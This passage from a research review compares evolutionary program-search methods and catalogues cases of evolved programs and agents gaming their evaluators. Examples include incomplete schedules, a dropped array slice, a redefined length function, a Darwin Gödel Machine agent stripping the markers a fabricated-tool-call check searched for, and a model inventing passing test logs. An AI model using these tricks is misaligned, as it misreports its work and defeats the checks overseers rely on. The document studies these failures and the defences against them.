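No method was significantly better than this baseline across the 12 pairings of model and problem. The most promising method edited a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best one otherwise. Its p-value was 0.023 before correcting for the number of methods tested and 0.678 after. Versions with all of OpenEvolve's parts ranked last. They would probably have looked even worse with equal token budgets, because their prompts include extra programs.

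This is evidence against elaborate archives on these problems, but not against evolution, because the baseline already selects the best program and builds on it. Five runs per method may also be too few to detect small improvements.

Gupta and colleagues got a better result by choosing among methods during the search. They started 12 runs with various methods, kept the best five after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three quarters. This costs the same as five complete runs:

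12 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 5.

The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. Gupta and colleagues simulated this policy from runs they had already recorded.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Which method performs best can depend on how a study divides a fixed number of proposals among runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined the same five tasks and three evolutionary methods. For k runs of t proposals each, the budget is B = k × t, so 800 proposals could be divided into four runs of 200 or 40 runs of 20.

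On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best expected score from one run, 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX. With the best of 40 runs, EvoX was ahead, 0.0352 to 0.0350. The difference between the methods is much smaller than the gain from running either one 40 times, so comparing one run of each could easily put the wrong method ahead.

The best way to divide proposals among runs also varied. On the language model server task, with about 800 proposals, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The division made little difference on that task, since EvoX's expected score was 26.254 from one run and 26.256 from 40. But some searches stopped improving early, and their later proposals would have been better used on new runs.

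### The same test for the Darwin Gödel Machine

All these studies except the agent-design test evolved programs that solve a problem directly. For self-editing agents, testing costs much more than editing. Testing one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and a single edit takes far fewer model calls than 60 repairs. Once testing is included, a fresh edit of the first agent would cost nearly as much as an evolved one, so the six-to-one price difference for algorithms does not apply to these agents.

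Even so, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the DGM's main run on SWE-bench cost far more than the versions they compared it with.

| Version | Estimated cost | Best score | Gain over the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | $22,000 | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Fixed designer | $10,000 | 39.0% | 19.0 points |
| No archive | $10,000 | 23.0% | 3.0 points |

The fixed designer gained 1.9 points per $1,000 and the full DGM about 1.4. For the price of one DGM run, the fixed designer could have been run twice and the better agent kept, but that alone would probably not have closed the 11-point gap. The better of two runs is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so closing the gap would require a standard deviation of nearly 20 points. Three full DGM runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3.

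A longer run with the fixed designer might have improved further, although its gains had already tapered off. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. That is reasonable if the improvement continues, but one run of 80 iterations cannot show that it does.

The experiment also lacks an independent-sampling control. Even with a fixed designer, the edits build on one another through the archive. With g₀ as the first agent, the missing control is

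c = g₀.modify(g₀),

repeated 80 times, with the best child kept. Each child would be one edit away from the first agent. If one such edit produced most of the gain, the rest of the search would have added little.

Results from other systems suggest that this control could do well. In one ELITE run, six of seven single edits to the same parent captured most of the final gain on SWE-bench Pro. El and colleagues effectively sampled agent designs independently by showing their designer only the starting designs. This did about as well on new questions as showing it the best designs so far. It also produced agents that cost less to run and, between them, answered the most questions correctly.

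A fair test would also match the cost of using the finished agents. The DGM's better agents generally cost more per task than the first agent, partly because some make several attempts and use a model to choose among them. In a fair test, the first agent would get the same number of attempts and the same selection method.

A fair comparison would therefore give the DGM, the fixed designer and independent sampling the same models, starting agent and total budget. It would repeat each search several times and test the best agents on held-out tasks. On SWE-bench, three runs of each method at $22,000 per run would cost $198,000. Polyglot would be much cheaper, because testing an agent on 60 exercises with o3-mini cost about $5. Testing 80 agents would cost about $400 per search, plus the cost of the edits.

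## Where evolved programs gamed their evaluators

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, even if it raises the score without doing the intended task. This is evaluator gaming, which papers also call reward hacking or objective hacking. A lucky score usually falls on a second test, but an exploit normally scores just as high again.

### How one loophole spreads

In one task from their comparison of evolution with independent sampling, Oved and colleagues had programs order 300 database transactions to finish quickly. Transactions that touch the same data have to wait for each other, so a good order reduces waiting. The top program scored about 21,000, five times the score of the best independently sampled program. It did so by scheduling only three of the transactions, which took almost no time to finish. The evaluator did not check that all 300 were included.

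Once a program games its evaluator, selection multiplies it. Suppose an archive holds nine valid programs that each score 4 and one exploit that scores 20, and the search draws parents in proportion to score. The exploit has a 20/56 chance (36%) of becoming the next parent. Its children inherit its code, and most small edits leave the exploit working. With two children that also score 20 in the archive, the chance that the next parent is an exploit rises to 60/96 (63%). If the search keeps only its ten best programs, ten such exploits will push out every valid one.

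Selection also works against repairs, because an edit that restored the other 297 transactions would cut the score from 20 to 4. A valid program that improved from 4 to 4.2 might be a real advance, but it would be unlikely to be selected over an invalid one that scored 20.

In the worst of Oved and colleagues' runs, the 69 highest-scoring programs differed in their text but all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

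Repeating the search makes a rare exploit more likely to end up as the final result. On this task, 3 of 120 runs (2.5%) ended with an incomplete schedule as their best program. If runs are independent, the chance that at least one run in 40 does so is

1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The exploit would then score highest of the 40. Someone who ran the search 40 times and kept the highest-scoring program would pick an exploit nearly two times in three, even though 39 runs in 40 end with a valid program.

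### The Darwin Gödel Machine's invented test logs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the DGM's agents on SWE-bench, sometimes fabricated a tool call and its result as ordinary text when its input grew very long. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent was working on the part of Django that opens a PostgreSQL database session. The model reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each one confirmed, but no test had run. The false log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent treated the fix as tested in later steps.

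The false report of passing tests looks more like a model error than a case of the DGM hacking its reward function, which is how Sakana AI presents it. The benchmark's own tests determined the score, so the false report gained the agent nothing and may have hidden a mistake it could have fixed. The DGM gamed its evaluation only when Zhang and colleagues asked it to fix the false reporting.

For that experiment they gave the search a new score. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code wrote special markers into the log next to the tool's name, input and result. If the same markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each:

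- up to one point for a log without invented tool use;
- up to one more, available only with a clean log, for using tools in every model call.

The agent's score was its average over the three tasks. An agent that never used a tool could have a clean log. While editing, the agents could not see the code that checked for invented tool use, and they were instructed not to change the markers.

The search ran for 150 iterations. Node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, which is the average an agent would get with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool calls to make invented calls easier to detect. Later agents in the lineage tried to handle invented calls, for example by deleting the text of a tool call when no tool had run. The model could still invent a call, but the agent was less likely to mistake it for a real one. Zhang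 and colleagues found no gaming here and describe the problem of invented calls as solved to some extent.

Node 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem of invented tool use. The second edit removed the markers that the detection function searched for, and the agent's code instead stored each tool call as a record with fields for the name, input and result. The records held all the same information, but the function found no markers and reported a clean log.

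The edit looks like ordinary tidying, and a comment in the code describes it as a switch to a structured format. Nothing in the edit shows whether the model meant to defeat the check. The search would have favoured it either way, because selection depends only on the score. In the main SWE-bench search, the same edit would probably have been harmless.

### Requirements that evaluators left out

The transaction evaluator did not check an obvious requirement, and many other published exploits rely on the same kind of gap. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve to ten computer systems problems. One concerned mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The evolved program had to spread the experts over a set of chips so that no chip had too much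 work. One program scored well by giving 97% of the experts a weight of zero, which left very little work to balance. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert.

They describe three more exploits:

- A program for placing models on chips deleted the variable that held the memory limit. This caused an error, which the program caught and ignored, so the limit no longer applied.
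- A program for copying data between cloud regions left out some of the data and cut the apparent cost by 90%.
- In a task about teams of agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation.

Oved and colleagues found related exploits on two of these problems. Some of their cloud transfer programs sent no data. Others delivered the data but supplied their own prices for the network connections, which the simulator used instead of the real ones. In the language model server task, the evaluator accepted programs that answered only 2% of requests. One such program would have ranked first under all three evolutionary methods if a separate rule had not excluded it.

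### A missing slice in cache-policy search

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same exploit twice in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results for every token (word or part of a word) in its input, and for a long text this cache can use more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy decides which entries to delete. The evolved policies had to delete 83% of the cache during the search and 88% in the final test. With the full cache, the model scored 95.7 on RULER, a set of long-input tasks.

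Two of the searches returned policies that scored 95.6, suspiciously close to the result with nothing deleted. Both policies had in fact kept everything. The original selection code was

np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]

The first part of the expression lists the positions of all entries, with the k highest-scoring ones last. The slice [-k:] then keeps only those k. In both searches the model had dropped the slice, so the policy returned every position. The evaluator measured the quality of the answers but did not count the entries kept. With the slice restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best policy from Poudel and colleagues' other searches scored 84.6.

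Forgetting a slice is a common programming mistake, and a fairly small open model wrote these edits. Most likely, the model forgot the slice by accident and selection favored the resulting program.

For later searches, Poudel and colleagues put the selection function outside the section that the model was allowed to edit and marked the boundary with comments. In a run of 1,500 iterations, the best program at iteration 1,073 was a valid policy that scored 90.7, within about half a point of their best policy under the same conditions. At iteration 1,264, the top-scoring program reached about 96, but it had dropped the slice again, this time inside the selection function that was meant to be protected.

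OpenEvolve, the software running the search, did not enforce the boundary. Its standard prompt never mentioned the comments, and it applied edits anywhere in the file. The exploit produced a false result and also caused the search to lose a good one, the valid policy from iteration 1,073.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but its users still encountered exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months, and calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One of them described a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it.

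Python lets a program decide what the built-in length function returns for objects it defines. If an evaluator uses that function to count points, a program could make a list of ten points appear to have 1,000 without changing the evaluator's code. Copying the points into an ordinary list before counting them would close this particular loophole.

Another mathematician found that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often exploiting a loophole in the evaluator. Users also reported that closing these loopholes took a lot of work because they could rarely foresee them.

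In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had sped up programs for graphics chips by 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers tested some of the code and found that the gains were not real. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check. The company said it had tightened the evaluation and would revise its paper.

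### Behaviour that the score leaves out

An agent can solve its tasks as intended and still become less safe if the evaluator measures only task success. For example, an agent that deletes files without asking permission may finish more tasks within the time limit than one that asks, so a search that counts only finished tasks would favour it. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a search could introduce security weaknesses and amplify them over generations, though they found no harmful behaviour in the DGM's agents.

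The scaffold can affect safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. In that study, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. The paper also cites AgentBreeder, an evolutionary search over teams of agents by Rosser and Foerster, which improved safety by 79.4%. Because that search was looking for safe scaffolds, its result shows that selection for safety can work but doesn't show what happens when a search selects only for capability.

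*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by Shuai Shao and colleagues, reports that agents' safety behaviour weakened as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and that agents introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. This shows that agents can become less safe while they improve themselves, but the results do not isolate the effect of selection.

A more direct test would run the same safety tests, with the same model, on the first and last agents from a search that scored only capability. A third group of agents, edited the same number of times but not selected by score, would show whether selection or editing in general caused any change. Without such a comparison, the claim that selection for capability weakens safety is plausible but unproven.

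An agent that edits its own scaffold can also delete any safety rules written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* therefore keeps every safeguard where the agent cannot change it. The agent that writes the edits works in an isolated environment with limited network access. A fixed check accepts only edits to the scaffold, and a separate scan searches the logs for gaming. The paper also recommends that people review evolved code before using it.

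Robeyns and colleagues suggest, but did not try, adding safety tests to the benchmark that each new agent must pass before it edits the next one. The AgentBreeder result is encouraging, but agents can game a safety score like any other. The DGM's tool-use score was also meant to make agents more trustworthy, and the top-scoring agent had removed the markers.

### Hidden checks and fixed settings

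Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the check for invented tool use more often when they could read its code, though they give no rates. Node 114 still gamed the check when the code was hidden. The agents knew that the markers existed because their instructions told them to leave the markers alone. Hiding a check makes deliberate exploits harder to design, but a model can still defeat the check by accident.

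Some searches lock the most important parts of the evaluation instead of hiding them. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) used evolution to find faster ways to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. The model writing the edits could change any part of the training program, but the evaluator overwrote certain settings when it ran the program, including the training data, the test data and the length of the test passages.

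The evaluator also supplied its own loss function, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and its own masks, which control what text the model can see. Otherwise, a program could appear to succeed by calculating the loss in an easier way or by letting the model see the words it was supposed to predict.

This protection also stops the search from discovering a better loss function. The search still found a program that finished training in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the existing record. Jin and colleagues don't report how many exploits the fixed settings prevented.

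Better evidence supports checking the finished output. In Oved and colleagues' study, the evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem checked each answer for validity, and none of the 240 runs on these problems ended with an exploit. Poudel and colleagues added a similar check to their search. Their evaluator rejects a policy as invalid, instead of giving it a low score, if it returns the wrong number of entries, repeats an entry, or includes a position outside the cache. These rules are easy to write when the requirements are few and exact. In a larger system, the developer may not notice that a requirement is missing until a program exploits the gap.

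### Narrower edits

Cheng and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could edit only marked sections, though they don't give counts. Their example is the deleted memory limit, a variable the model could not have removed if it had been outside the editable section. They recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs larger changes.

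This defence depends on software that enforces the boundary. Poudel and colleagues later found that OpenEvolve, one of the three systems Cheng and colleagues used, applied edits outside the marked section. They propose a change of about ten lines to reject such edits, and a sentence in the prompt to tell the model about the boundary.

Even a well-enforced boundary leaves some exploits open. A scheduler can omit 297 transactions without touching the evaluator, because it is supposed to decide what goes into the schedule.

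### A second model as screener

A second model can check each candidate for evaluator exploits before it enters the archive. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tried this on the 26-circle packing problem in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. In their system, Vesper, coding agents read files, edit the program and test it before submitting it. A separate agent running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini then inspects the code and rejects it if it seems to exploit the evaluator.

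Each row of the table covers two runs. The number of candidates and the share rejected are averages, and each score is the higher of the two.

| Model writing the programs | Screening | Candidates | Rejected | Highest score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
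| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

In another version, where GPT-5.2-Codex could also search a database of earlier attempts, the screener rejected 16.6% of the candidates.

Screening kept the absurd scores out of the archive but did not lead to a better packing. Ishibashi and colleagues write that screening improved the results with GPT-5.2-Codex, but the best valid scores in their table are the same with and without it. With the smaller model, screening rejected nothing, and the best score was slightly lower than without it. They suggest that screening used tokens that could have gone toward generating more candidates. They don't report how often the screener was wrong, so it may have rejected some valid programs and let some exploits through.

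Simple geometry would have caught the largest scores. Circles that don't overlap inside a unit square have a total area of at most 1, so

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so it can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues later applied a similar rule, excluding every score above 3 from the results of the unscreened runs. A limit like this is easy to check, but it would miss a program that scored 2.64 by letting its circles overlap slightly.

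The unscreened runs also show that an exploit doesn't always ruin a search. They matched the best valid score even though their archives contained impossible scores. One likely reason is that Vesper drew 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring 80% of programs, so valid programs kept producing children.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models game evaluators more often. Their results fit this, but they compared only two models, with two runs per setting. How much access the model has may also matter. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote about 1,500 candidate programs per run through OpenEvolve, which gave it no access to the files, and none got an impossible score. The same model seems to have gamed the evaluator much more when it could explore the code and run tests.

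### Running programs again

Oved and colleagues audited their results by rerunning programs and checking directly how much of the task each one had completed. They reran a program only if its score beat the best verified score. This took about six extra runs per search instead of 200. On transaction scheduling, the audit removed evolution's apparent fivefold lead over independent sampling.

Repeating a run cannot expose every exploit. Cloud transfer programs that supplied false prices did so again when rerun, and only a comparison with the original network revealed them. Seven of the winning cloud transfer programs failed to run a second time. Oved and colleagues recommend that the evaluator store how much of the task each candidate completed, which would have made all the reruns unnecessary.

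### Human review

People caught node 114 by reading the two edits in its lineage. Poudel and colleagues found the cache exploits after an implausibly high score of 95.6 led them to check which entries the policies had kept.

Review is harder when a search produces more code. An AlphaEvolve experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* therefore relied mainly on score curves, the constructions and pictures of them. They often ran a short experiment first, looked for cheating, corrected the evaluator and started again.

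AlphaEvolve's interface also includes a critique agent, which looks for known loopholes before the search begins. It identified many common ones, but new exploits still appeared regularly during the searches. The study does not report how many exploits the agent prevented or how many the mathematicians missed. A person can notice an exploit that no automatic check covers, but only if the result looks wrong.

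### How common gaming is

Oved and colleagues provide the clearest counts. For each task, they checked the best program from each run.

| Task | What the exploit did | Runs with such a program as their best |
|---|---|---|
| Language model servers | Answered about 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | Scheduled 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloud data transfer | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
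| Cloud data transfer | Reported false prices | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | None found | 0 of 120 |

The exploit rate ranged from zero to 18% across tasks, even though every task used the same model and search methods. This suggests that the evaluator was the main cause. Results on circle packing support this, since Oved and colleagues found no exploits on that task, while Vesper produced scores above ten billion on it.

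The model may matter too. The runs in the table used GPT-5 mini. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, all 118 winning transaction schedules that Oved and colleagues checked were complete, but three cloud transfer programs still reported false prices.

These figures do not give a general rate. Oved and colleagues took their three systems tasks from a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues' group put together, so some exploits in the two studies concern the same problems. The result also depends on what is counted. A run with 69 copies of one exploit counts once in the table above but would count 69 times in Vesper's figures, which are shares of all candidates.

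Most other reports describe single cases without saying how many programs the researchers examined. Researchers are also more likely to publish a striking exploit than an audit that found nothing, which would make gaming look more common than it is. But an exploit that nobody notices gets published as a good result, as happened at first with the AI CUDA Engineer.
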